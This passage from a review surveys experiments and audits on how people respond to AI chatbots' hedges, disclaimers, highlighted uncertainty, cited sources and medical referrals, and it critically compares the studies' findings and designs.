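A later experiment deliberately added hedges to wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a human described pieces and an AI placed them. Most participants could not see the AI's board, so they had to judge from its message whether it had picked the right piece. With the AI's original messages, they accepted 78% of wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones.

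The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to each message, and a hedge to the messages about wrong moves. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of correct ones. The description accounted for part of this improvement. When the researchers instead placed the hedge wherever the model's uncertainty was high, people deferred to the hedge without making better decisions. The model's uncertainty hardly predicted its errors, with a discrimination score of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

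Kim's hedges were no better targeted, since the researchers placed them at random, yet they improved accuracy. The results probably differed because Kim's participants could look up an answer that a hedge made them doubt, and the people judging the puzzle moves could not. An evaluator therefore can't judge whether a phrase such as "I'm not sure" is effective without considering where the model uses it and what the reader can check.

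### Tentative answers that sound confident

Readers may not hear doubt in milder wording at all. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 short chatbot exchanges about common health problems. An AI tool had written eight of the answers in a confident tone and seven in a tentative one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the chatbot sounded confident. Averaging the published ratings for each kind of answer gives:

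| | Confident wording | Tentative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Inaccurate advice | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The accuracy of the advice affected how confident the chatbot sounded to participants, but the wording made almost no difference. Participants may have judged the chatbot's confidence partly by whether they believed the advice. If so, a survey question about how confident an answer sounds partly measures whether readers believed it, not just whether they noticed its hedges.

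The tentative answers may also not have sounded very tentative. One described a headache with visual disturbance as "probably just eye strain or dehydration", where "probably" is a hedge but "just" plays the problem down. Denecke and Gabarron did not test whether participants perceived the two tones as different. Some participants wrote that words like "probably" and "maybe" had lowered their confidence, but the researchers used language models to summarise these comments and did not check the summaries against human coding.

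Disclaimers had no consistent link with whether participants said they would seek a second opinion. Depending on the answer, 50% to 89% said they would after answers with a disclaimer, compared with 41% to about 88% after answers without one.

This survey can't show what caused any of these differences. Accuracy, tone and disclaimer each had two versions, so testing all eight combinations for each of the five health problems would have taken 40 answers. The survey used only 15, so two answers that differed in their disclaimer usually also differed in tone, accuracy or what they told the person to do. Everyone saw the answers in the same order, so some differences may have arisen because people became more critical or more tired as they went on. The disclaimers themselves varied, and one version, "Please consult a healthcare provider", directly recommends a second opinion. Participants also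 reported only what they intended to do about imaginary symptoms.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) is better designed to isolate tone. The researchers randomly assigned hedged, neutral or confident wording to AI explanations, regardless of whether they contained errors, and changed only the words that expressed certainty.

#### A disclaimer that contradicts its answer

One of Denecke and Gabarron's answers tells a person with heartburn to "just ignore it" because "Heartburn is never dangerous". It then adds that the advice is not a substitute for a professional medical opinion. This disclaimer doesn't give someone who believes that heartburn is never dangerous any reason to ask a professional about it.

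About 77% of participants disagreed that the heartburn answer was accurate, and 89% said they would seek a second opinion. But the disclaimer may have contributed nothing to this, since about 88% said the same after an inaccurate answer about a rash, which had no disclaimer. The 11% who thought the heartburn advice was accurate most needed protection, and the disclaimer did not correct the false claim for them.

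One of the chest-pain answers warned of a possible heart attack and told the person to call emergency services, so its reminder that it could not replace medical care fit its advice much better than the heartburn answer's disclaimer did. An evaluator who checked only whether a disclaimer was present would give both answers the same credit. The writer of the heartburn answer would have to remove "never dangerous" to make it safer, but a search for disclaimers would not detect that phrase.

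### How likely is "likely"?

Even readers who recognise a hedge disagree about how much doubt it expresses. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models put uncertainty into words, reports studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same expression as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one.

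The best-known tests concern reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The IPCC defines its terms numerically, with "unlikely" meaning below 33% and "very likely" meaning above 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people eight sentences from these reports and asked what probability each was meant to convey. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, which means underestimating risks called "very likely" and overestimating those called "very unlikely".

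One group saw the sentences with the IPCC's table of definitions, as in the real reports. Another saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people understood the terms as the IPCC meant them without the numbers in the sentence, and 40% did with them. Including the range also made interpretations more similar across languages, but most still did not match the IPCC's definitions.

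Changing the definitions may help about as much as adding numerical ranges to the text. Budescu and colleagues asked Americans what the IPCC's terms meant to them in everyday use and set new ranges from their answers. About 40% of estimates from Australian and UK respondents fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were narrower and more extreme than ordinary usage. Budescu recommends both changes, with a range beside every term.

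A chatbot's readers are worse off than the IPCC's because they have no table defining its uncertainty terms. If the chatbot gave a percentage, readers would know how much confidence it was claiming, and an evaluator could check that figure against how often claims given that percentage are right. But people generally prefer to express uncertainty in words, partly because an exact number can suggest more precision than the speaker has.

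That objection partly applies to language models. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, one model assigned its moves an average probability of 97%, but only 53% of them were right. Showing these probabilities instead of a vague message would have given readers precise but badly wrong figures. Asking the model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one gave better, though still imperfect, estimates.

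### How models use the same words

Models interpret these words mostly as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*) asked 19 models to rate the likelihood conveyed by each of 11 expressions from 0 to 100. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people in earlier studies, but tended to give them higher numbers. "Possible" averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people, and most models also rated "unlikely" higher than people did. So if a model describes a side effect as unlikely, a reader who takes the word in its usual sense may expect a lower risk than the model's estimate.

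This inference assumes that a model uses the same scale to choose words as to interpret them. Petridis and colleagues tested this by giving each model a number, asking for a matching word and then asking what number the word meant. GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four of the smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

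Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of probability estimates and had them pick a term from a fixed list. GPT-5.4's choices were within about 8 percentage points of an expert scale on average, while most of the others were off by 24 to 41 points. The models tended to pick words that were too strong, which would make readers overestimate a risk. Petridis and colleagues predict the opposite error, so readers can't simply adjust every model's words in one direction. The expert scale draws on the IPCC's definitions, so even a model that followed it perfectly would probably use "very likely" in a sense that most of the public misreads.

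All nine models were worse at describing how reliable an estimate was. An estimate that a drug has a 5% risk of a side effect is more reliable if it comes from a trial of 10,000 people than from a trial of 40, and a careful caveat would reflect that difference. The models mostly used "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" regardless of the data.

#### What happens if a reader takes the words at face value?

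A model can define "very likely" correctly and still attach it to wrong answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, looked at science questions that GPT-4o had answered after they prompted it to express uncertainty. For each expression, they calculated the probability that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right:

| Expression | Best fit to GPT-4o's answers | Average meaning for people |
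|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 68% | 92% |
| "I think" | 71% | 63% |
| "very likely" | 36% | 85% |
| "likely" | 0% | 66% |

A reader who took these words at face value would have trusted "very likely" more than "I think", but would have done better to do the opposite. However, these values come from one older model on one set of questions, and the 0% for "likely" is too extreme to reflect how GPT-4o generally uses the word.

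Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, found that it would be difficult for readers to learn how much confidence a particular model's hedges reflect. They estimated 13 models' confidence in each sentence by generating further answers to the same question and checking how many contradicted it. They then used the average confidence behind each hedge to predict confidence in new sentences containing it. For GPT-5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the prediction was off by 0.11 on average for the same kind of task and 0.26 for a different kind. A reader who had learned what "probably" meant in the model's history answers could badly misjudge what it meant in its medical ones.

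Models also had similar levels of confidence when they used different hedges. For most models, the ranking of hedges by confidence was fairly consistent from task to task, but for many this was largely because sentences with no hedge differed so much from the rest. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the correlation between rankings on different tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers may therefore learn more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

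Hedges give readers limited help in spotting wrong answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 and should roughly double the odds that an answer is wrong. The absence of a hedge has a ratio of about 0.85, so it lowers those odds only slightly. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but so were 40% of unhedged ones. Readers are right to take a hedge seriously, but they will miss most of the errors if they take plain wording as a sign of confidence, because three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

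### Do readers take a caveat as a sign of honesty?

Comments from participants in Bickmore's and Todkar's studies suggested that a caveat could also increase trust by making the chatbot seem honest or self-aware. A few people in Kim's experiment were more cynical, with one suggesting that the AI hedged "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful", and others thinking it was protecting its credibility or avoiding liability. But 102 of the 186 people who saw hedges said the AI hedged because it had been unable to answer the question properly.

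A few remarks like these show that some people read the wording this way, but not how many do or whether it affects their behavior. The average ratings give little sign that hedges generally increased trust. On a five-point scale, belief that the AI in Kim's study was trustworthy averaged 3.90 without hedges, 3.86 with first-person hedges and 4.00 with impersonal ones, and these differences could easily be chance. First-person hedges clearly reduced people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91.

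If readers think a chatbot admits its doubts, they may trust its unhedged answers too much, assuming it is sure of them. In Kim's impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers, compared with 80.9% in the group whose AI never hedged. But both groups agreed equally often with unhedged wrong answers, so the extra agreement seems to have been with right answers. The first-person group showed no such increase, and Kim and colleagues did not test the difference.

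Kim and colleagues cite marketing experiments by Oba and Berger in which recommendations with a personal hedge such as "I feel like" persuaded people more than those with an impersonal hedge. If chatbots' hedges work the same way, "I'm not sure" on one answer could make readers more likely to accept a mistake in the next.

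## Do caveats tied to specific claims work better?

A claim-specific caveat, such as the one about the paracetamol limit, shows a reader who has time to check only one claim which one to check. Developers can try to do the same for any answer by marking its doubtful parts with scores or colours, but experiments have had mixed results.

### Where the estimates come from

A system can express doubt about a whole answer, each step of its reasoning, or single words. For an answer or a step, the simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. A statement such as "70% confident" is easy to read, but models often report high confidence in wrong answers.

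For single words, developers usually use token probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) turn these probabilities into a score for each word:

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability of the word's tokens)

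If a word consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its uncertainty is 1 − √(0.9 × 0.4) = 40%.

These scores measure doubt about which word to write next, which isn't the same as doubt about what is true. A model might split its probability between "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen", two names for the same drug, so that either word looks doubtful. It might also give the "4" in "4 grams" a probability of 99% because that is the usual limit, even if the reader weighs 45 kg and that dose would be dangerous. Marks based on these probabilities would flag the drug name but not the dose.

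### The same answers marked at three levels

Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 US adults, none of whom worked in medicine, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web. One group of 48 saw no marks. The other three groups, of the same size, saw one of these:

- a bar showing how uncertain the model said it was about the whole answer
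- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own stated uncertainty
- the text of the answer with its less probable words shaded in darker red

People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no marks. The extra agreement was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones, and no kind of mark significantly changed people's accuracy:

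| Marks | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Own final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Red shading made people more trusting, and Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the word-level marks reassured them. Most words in fluent text have a high probability, so much of a wrong answer can stay unshaded, and readers may take the unshaded words as confirmed. The experiment did not test this explanation, and similar highlighting in Bo's experiment made people follow advice less.

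The diagram of steps did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but people who saw it did less outside checking. They searched the web for 25% of the questions, compared with 34% for people without marks, and clicked links for 32%, compared with 56%. The paper also reports link-clicking rates of 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, which can't average 32%, so the size of the drop in link clicking is unclear. Villavicencio and colleagues think people used the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere.

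The drop in searching may have done less harm than it seems, because the diagram may have mostly saved people searches they didn't need. People with the diagram searched to check 34% of the wrong answers but only 16% of the right ones, while the group without marks showed no significant difference between the two. But people with the diagram were no more accurate, so searching to check wrong answers evidently didn't help them much. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, yet got only half the questions right.

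This experiment can't show which level of marking is best, because the estimation method and the display changed along with the level. Only the word-level marks used token probabilities, and only the step-level marks came in a diagram. People might have kept checking if they had seen the same step-level scores as shaded sentences. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level needs its own method and display in practice, which is a good reason to compare complete designs.

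The researchers also deliberately did not select answers for the accuracy of their uncertainty scores, because they wanted to show people what current methods produce. The lack of improvement may therefore be due more to the scores than to how people respond to marks. Experiments with more informative marks have had better results.

### Highlighting that helped people find errors

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space relative to its length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either a search engine or an AI search tool. On the last task, the AI tool often gave one car's cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of the people using it chose the right car, compared with 93% of those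 using the search engine. Nobody who got the wrong figure asked about it again.

In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI search tool built on GPT-3. One group saw a red mark on any measurement with a token probability of 50% or less. Another group also saw green marks on the other measurements, and a third saw no marks. On the task where the tool tended to be wrong, 26% of people without marks chose the right car, compared with 53% of those with only red marks and 58% of those with both colours.

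The marks worked by prompting people to check. Among people who saw marks and asked for the full comparison in their first query, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up question when the tool was wrong, compared with 5 of 24 when it was right. Without marks, 2 of 19 did when the tool was wrong and 2 of 19 when it was right. People's choices differed significantly between the groups, but their ratings of the tool's reliability did not.

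These marks came from token probabilities, as did the red shading that made people more trusting in Villavicencio's experiment. But Spatharioti and colleagues marked only measurements, which people needed to make their choice. They also arranged for the marks to be informative. They gave the tool the correct measurements in advance for every query except the first on the last task, so it was usually right and confident elsewhere. Anyone who asked again was likely to get the correct figure, whereas a real chatbot might repeat its mistake. Even in these favourable conditions, more than 40% of the people shown the marks chose the wrong car.

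The published version, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), also concludes that highlighting improved decisions.

#### Marking what programmers would change

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing which tokens to mark in AI-written code. Thirty programmers at a technology company each corrected three short pieces of code written by OpenAI's Codex, with up to ten minutes per piece. One piece had no marks, one had marks on the least probable tokens, and one had marks on the tokens that other programmers were most likely to change.

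To find out what programmers would change, the researchers had six people correct each piece of code, then marked whatever at least four of them had edited. They kept the total amount of marked text almost the same for both methods, at 205 characters for token probabilities and 203 for likely edits.

One piece of code was meant to convert numbers to base 7 but added an unwanted zero to every result. The marks for likely edits singled out that zero. The marks for improbable tokens fell on correct words such as "if", "else" and "return", where the program could have continued in several acceptable ways.

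Programmers finished in an average of 8.6 minutes with marks for likely edits, 9.3 without marks and 9.6 with marks for improbable tokens. Only the difference in time between the two kinds of marks was clearly significant. Their code passed 50% of the tests with marks for likely edits, 38% without marks and 30% with marks for improbable tokens, but these differences could be due to chance.

The programmers left 54% of the tokens likely to be edited unchanged when they were unmarked, but only 35% when they were marked. Marking improbable tokens made little difference, with 74% left unchanged when marked and 77% when unmarked. The programmers seem to have learned to ignore these marks, which mostly fell on correct code, and one said there were so many that they were just noise.

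Vasconcelos and colleagues call this a best case for marking likely edits, because they based the marks on people's corrections to the same code. A coding tool would have to predict corrections to code that nobody had reviewed. It could learn from programmers' past edits, but would then tend to miss the kinds of mistakes programmers overlook.

#### Describing where a system tends to fail

Both experiments depended on knowing in advance where the AI had gone wrong or was likely to. A developer with that knowledge can also tell users what kinds of mistakes to expect. The car search tool, for example, could have come with a note that it sometimes gives cargo space with the seats up. Blanchard and colleagues judged such descriptions promising, though on limited evidence.

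A warning based on the model's past mistakes would work even when the model was confident in the wrong figure, because it wouldn't depend on the model's own estimate of its accuracy. But the developer would first have to find the pattern in those mistakes, and readers would have to recognise when it applied to their question.

### Why sources can help where explanations mislead

Instead of marking a claim as doubtful, a chatbot can give readers something to judge it by. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources or with both:

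| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so people relied on the answers more appropriately.

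Explanations and sources probably had different effects because their information came from different places. Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT explain why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong. The sources were real, mostly accurate web pages that could contradict the answer. In their comments, 45 participants said they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with its sources.

However, 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source, and overall people clicked on one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though those who clicked may also have been more careful in general.

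Sources can also make a wrong answer look more credible to someone who doesn't open them. When wrong answers came with sources but no explanation, people's confidence in their own final answers averaged 5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 when they came with neither. Some participants said that just seeing links made an answer more believable. If the links had been fake or irrelevant, they might have increased trust without giving readers any way to find the error.

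People who saw sources alone were less likely to accept wrong answers than people who also saw an explanation, but they were also less likely to accept right ones. If the rates in the table held however accurate the AI was, people would get more answers right with sources and an explanation than with sources alone once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Current chatbots do better than that on many everyday questions, so an evaluator who looked only at wrong answers could favour a design that left most users worse off.

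#### When an answer contradicts itself

Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83% when it was consistent.

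Kim and colleagues did not plan these contradictions, which occurred in the explanations for only three questions. Those questions may have been easier in other ways. Still, marking a contradiction is useful because at least one of the conflicting claims must be wrong, however high the model's confidence in each.

### Telling readers what to check and how

Mei and colleagues' U-Lens interface ranks the doubtful passages in a long answer, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests what to do about it, such as looking up a date or asking the model to clarify a vague phrase. It also looks for parts of the answer that conflict with each other.

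Mei and colleagues ranked passages using a statistical model that predicts whether a passage is supported from token probabilities and similar signals. They trained it on 7,059 passages from AI answers, after another AI had checked each passage using web searches. Its scores should therefore be more informative than the raw probabilities.

In the U-Lens study, 18 people aged 18 to 26 each checked two long AI answers before passing them to an imaginary teammate. They used U-Lens for one answer and, for the other, a simpler interface that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Because both interfaces used the same statistical model, the study is a better test of presentation than one in which the source of the estimates also changes. However, the interfaces differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show whether U-Lens's ranking, explanations or suggestions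 helped most.

Participants could make only five checks per answer. With U-Lens, they used an average of 0.13 checks on passages that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the simpler labels. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29, and wrote better notes for the teammate about what they had checked and what remained uncertain.

People correctly judged whether a passage was accurate for 72.5% of the passages they checked with U-Lens and 62.5% of those they checked with the labels. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for this difference would run from about −7 to 27 percentage points, so the study is too small to distinguish a large benefit from no benefit. U-Lens seems to have helped people choose what to check, but it may not have helped them judge whether it was true.

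Participants took the action U-Lens recommended in 43 of 90 checks. Some who chose a different action still used the explanation to word a better question. In interviews, one participant criticised labels that mark a whole sentence: "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" Others found U-Lens's explanations too long.

### When does a specific caveat help?

The marks that helped most fell on real errors and were few enough to check. Suppose a 200-word answer contains one wrong number, and a system marks 80% of wrong words and 10% of correct ones. A mark multiplies the odds that a word is wrong by eight. But the system also marks about 20 correct words in each answer, so readers would have to check about 26 marks for each error they found.

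If the system applied the same test to only the answer's ten numbers, readers would need to check about two marks per error. This may help explain why token probabilities were useful for car measurements but not when used to shade the text of whole medical answers. A chatbot could mark only doses, dates, prices and other details that a decision depends on, if it can tell which ones matter to the reader.

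Checking also has to be quick and likely to succeed. With U-Lens, people took an average of 2.65 minutes from choosing how to check a passage to saving their judgement. At that rate, finding the wrong number would take more than an hour if any word could be marked, and about six minutes if only numbers were. In the car experiment, people only had to ask again. The medical questions were so difficult that people often got them wrong even when they could search the web, and a better mark would not have fixed that.

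#### Errors in the unmarked text

Marking some passages can make errors in the unmarked ones harder to find. One programmer in Vasconcelos's study said of unmarked code, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." A U-Lens user said that if an error were in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence." Six of the 18 U-Lens users also worried that the marks had fragmented their reading.

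Marks don't help with omissions either. The base-7 code also failed to handle the number zero, and some programmers missed this in every version.

Whether marks help overall therefore depends on what share of errors they cover. Suppose readers notice 30% of errors when nothing is marked. With marks, they notice 60% of marked errors but only 10% of unmarked ones, because they trust unmarked text more. If the marks cover 80% of errors, readers notice 50% in total, so the marks help. If the marks cover only 25%, about the share of wrong answers that models hedged in *Wrong with Confidence*, readers notice 22.5%, which is less than they would notice without marks.

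## How common are caveats in real use, and what do users do next?

In experiments, researchers decide which answers carry a caveat, but in ordinary use that depends on the chatbot. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's published guidelines tell its models to include disclaimers directing people to licensed professionals, and Anthropic has said much the same about its chatbot, Claude. Researchers who counted how often models do this got very different results, mainly because they counted different things.

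### The decline in medical disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images. The questions were ones people often type into search engines and health websites. The images were mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, each with a question such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" Each model was given each item three times.

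A disclaimer counted only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count, because it does not describe the model's limits.

By this definition, 26.3% of answers to health questions had a disclaimer in 2022, 12.4% in 2023, 7.5% in 2024 and 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The later averages also depend on which models were sampled. In 2024, for example, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. But all four models from 2025 included one in 2.1% of answers or fewer, and two never did.

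For images, the paper reports that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but its results for individual models don't support the 2025 figure. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, while the other three models included almost none. Weighting models and image types equally gives a 2025 rate of about 10%, which is still about half the 2023 rate.

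Disclaimers were rarest in answers about medication safety and drug interactions. GPT-3.5 Turbo included them in only 0.3% of those answers, compared with 80.7% of its answers about mental health.

Sharma and colleagues could not determine why disclaimers declined, because developers don't publish how they train this behaviour. MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, quoted in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, suggests that companies may be trying to win more trust as they compete for users. Sharma and colleagues did not test this explanation.

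### Counts that include advice to see a doctor

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) used a broader definition that included any advice to consult a professional. The researchers gave four models 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms. Of the 908 answers, 97% included advice to consult a professional and fewer than 1% had no caveat at all. In Sharma's study, Grok 3 never said it was not a doctor, but in Reis's it explicitly told people to see one in 89% of its answers.

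Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of caveat in *Curbside Chatbots*, the largest recent count. They asked 41 models what they would recommend in 19 invented cases, nearly all involving mental health conditions. They wrote each case as a clinician, a relative or the patient might describe it.

| Study | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models | Saying it is not a medical professional or not qualified | 0.97% |
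| Flathers and colleagues | Saying it is an AI, not a doctor or not qualified | 11% |
| Flathers and colleagues | Advice to consult a professional | 85% |
| Reis and colleagues | Advice to consult a professional | 97% |

Answers from OpenAI's models seem to no longer include a disclaimer that the model isn't a doctor, but they still include advice to consult a professional. In Flathers's audit of answers to patients, the disclaimer appeared in 12% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and 0% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The advice appeared in 94% and 100%, respectively.

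Disclaimer rates did not simply decline in other developers' models. Grok 4.3 included a disclaimer in 56% of its answers to patients, although Grok 3 had included none in Sharma's test. Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91%, and the newer Qwen 3.8 Max in 4%. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across model families or generations.

Even whether a caveat is present can be hard to judge. Two people reading the same answer agreed on whether it advised consulting a professional only 77% of the time, compared with 93% for disclaimers. In the same sample, the human readers found advice to consult a professional in 74% of answers, while the AI judge found it in 85%, so the whole audit's figure, also 85%, may be too high.

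Disclaimer rates also differ widely between image studies, so the rate for one set of prompts is evidently a poor guide to the rate for another. On mammograms, Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in no more than 11.7% of answers from any version of GPT-4o they tested. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of low back pain, found them in 82.8% of answers to text questions and 28% of answers about images.

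#### How much does a referral tell the reader?

Like a general notice, advice that appears in nearly every answer does little to distinguish one case from another. Reis and colleagues had a doctor and a psychologist rate how urgent each question was. Their counts imply that models explicitly told people to see a professional in 98% of answers to high-urgency questions and 82% of answers to other questions. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so this advice gives readers almost no indication of whether their symptoms are serious.

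Urgent referrals were more informative. Models gave them in 5% of answers to low-urgency questions and 33% of answers to the others. An evaluator who counted any referral as a caveat would miss this difference.

Specific caveats may also be common where the risk is well known. Flathers and colleagues ran a keyword search on 541 answers that mentioned benzodiazepines (sedatives that can cause dependence) for a person with anxiety. All but two warned of dependence, set a time limit or said that the drug was not a first choice. The search can't show whether a patient would have understood these warnings, but a count of disclaimers would have missed them.

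### Health warnings in Google's AI Overviews

Google hides the health disclaimer for its search summaries behind "Show more." According to a 2026 Irish Examiner report, the disclaimer tells readers to consult a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis and adds that "AI responses may include mistakes." A Google spokesperson replied that the summaries themselves frequently mention seeking medical attention when appropriate.

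In an audit of Google searches about baby care and pregnancy, only 11% of the AI Overviews advised consulting a health professional. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran the 1,508 searches in April 2025 for *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, and Google showed an AI Overview for 84% of them.

Google's "when appropriate" allows for this, since a parent who asks how long baby acne lasts may not need a doctor. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established which searches should carry advice to consult a professional. But the rate was not much higher for a set of yes-or-no questions, many of which asked whether something was safe. Of those summaries, 13% to 21% said it was important to consult a professional, depending on how the question was phrased.

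The result differs from the 97% in Reis's study partly because of the questions, since Reis and colleagues selected people who described symptoms and wanted advice. Still, someone who moves from a chatbot to a search engine can't assume that the lack of a referral means the same thing in both.

Some readers may not know that an AI wrote the search summary they are reading. In October 2026, Schwartz reported in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* that the "AI Overview" label had disappeared from some desktop results but remained on mobile. Readers who take the summary for an ordinary search result can't apply what they know about AI mistakes to it.

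### What people type next

Researchers can't tell what readers do with caveats just by counting them. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI health guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform. Chat logs that users have shared give researchers a partial view of ordinary use, on health and other topics.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, from 98,007 conversations. The conversations came from two collections: ShareChat, which contains chats that people posted publicly, and WildChat, whose users agreed to have their ChatGPT conversations recorded. A language model sorted the users' messages into four groups:

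- accepting, where the user carried on without visibly questioning the answer
- checking, where the user asked for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?"
- challenging, where the user disputed the answer or proposed a different one
- not qualifying, where the answer contained nothing to check or the message didn't engage with it

About three-quarters of the pairs qualified. Of these, 28.7% showed scrutiny, meaning that the user checked or challenged the answer.

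Biswas and Lin then compared answers with and without particular features, adjusting for the opening topic, the model, the answer's length and its place in the conversation. Their measure is a relative risk ratio:

ratio for checking = (P(check) ÷ P(accept) with the feature) / (P(check) ÷ P(accept) without it)

The ratio for challenging works the same way, and 1 means no association.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
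|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Suggestion to check or seek confirmation | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

The association with hedges is small. Suppose that after unhedged answers, 70 out of 100 users accept, 12 check and 18 challenge. The ratios for hedges would raise the share who check or challenge from 30% to about 31%, while the ratios for disclaimers would raise it to about 40%.

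The associations also varied by task. When people wanted technical help, they were slightly more likely to check a hedged answer (1.08) but less likely to challenge it (0.86). For practical guidance, probably the closest category to the sore-back question, neither hedges nor disclaimers were clearly associated with checking or challenging, though the estimates for disclaimers are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable association.

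Some conversations contained far more scrutiny than others. Among those with at least five qualifying messages, the top tenth had scrutiny in more than 70% of those messages. Users checked 21.9% of the time after a message where they had checked, compared with 8.2% after one where they had accepted. Most of that difference remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of messages within each conversation, so checking one answer seems to do little to make people check the next. This fits Yazan's experiment, in which some people checked regardless of the question and others never did.

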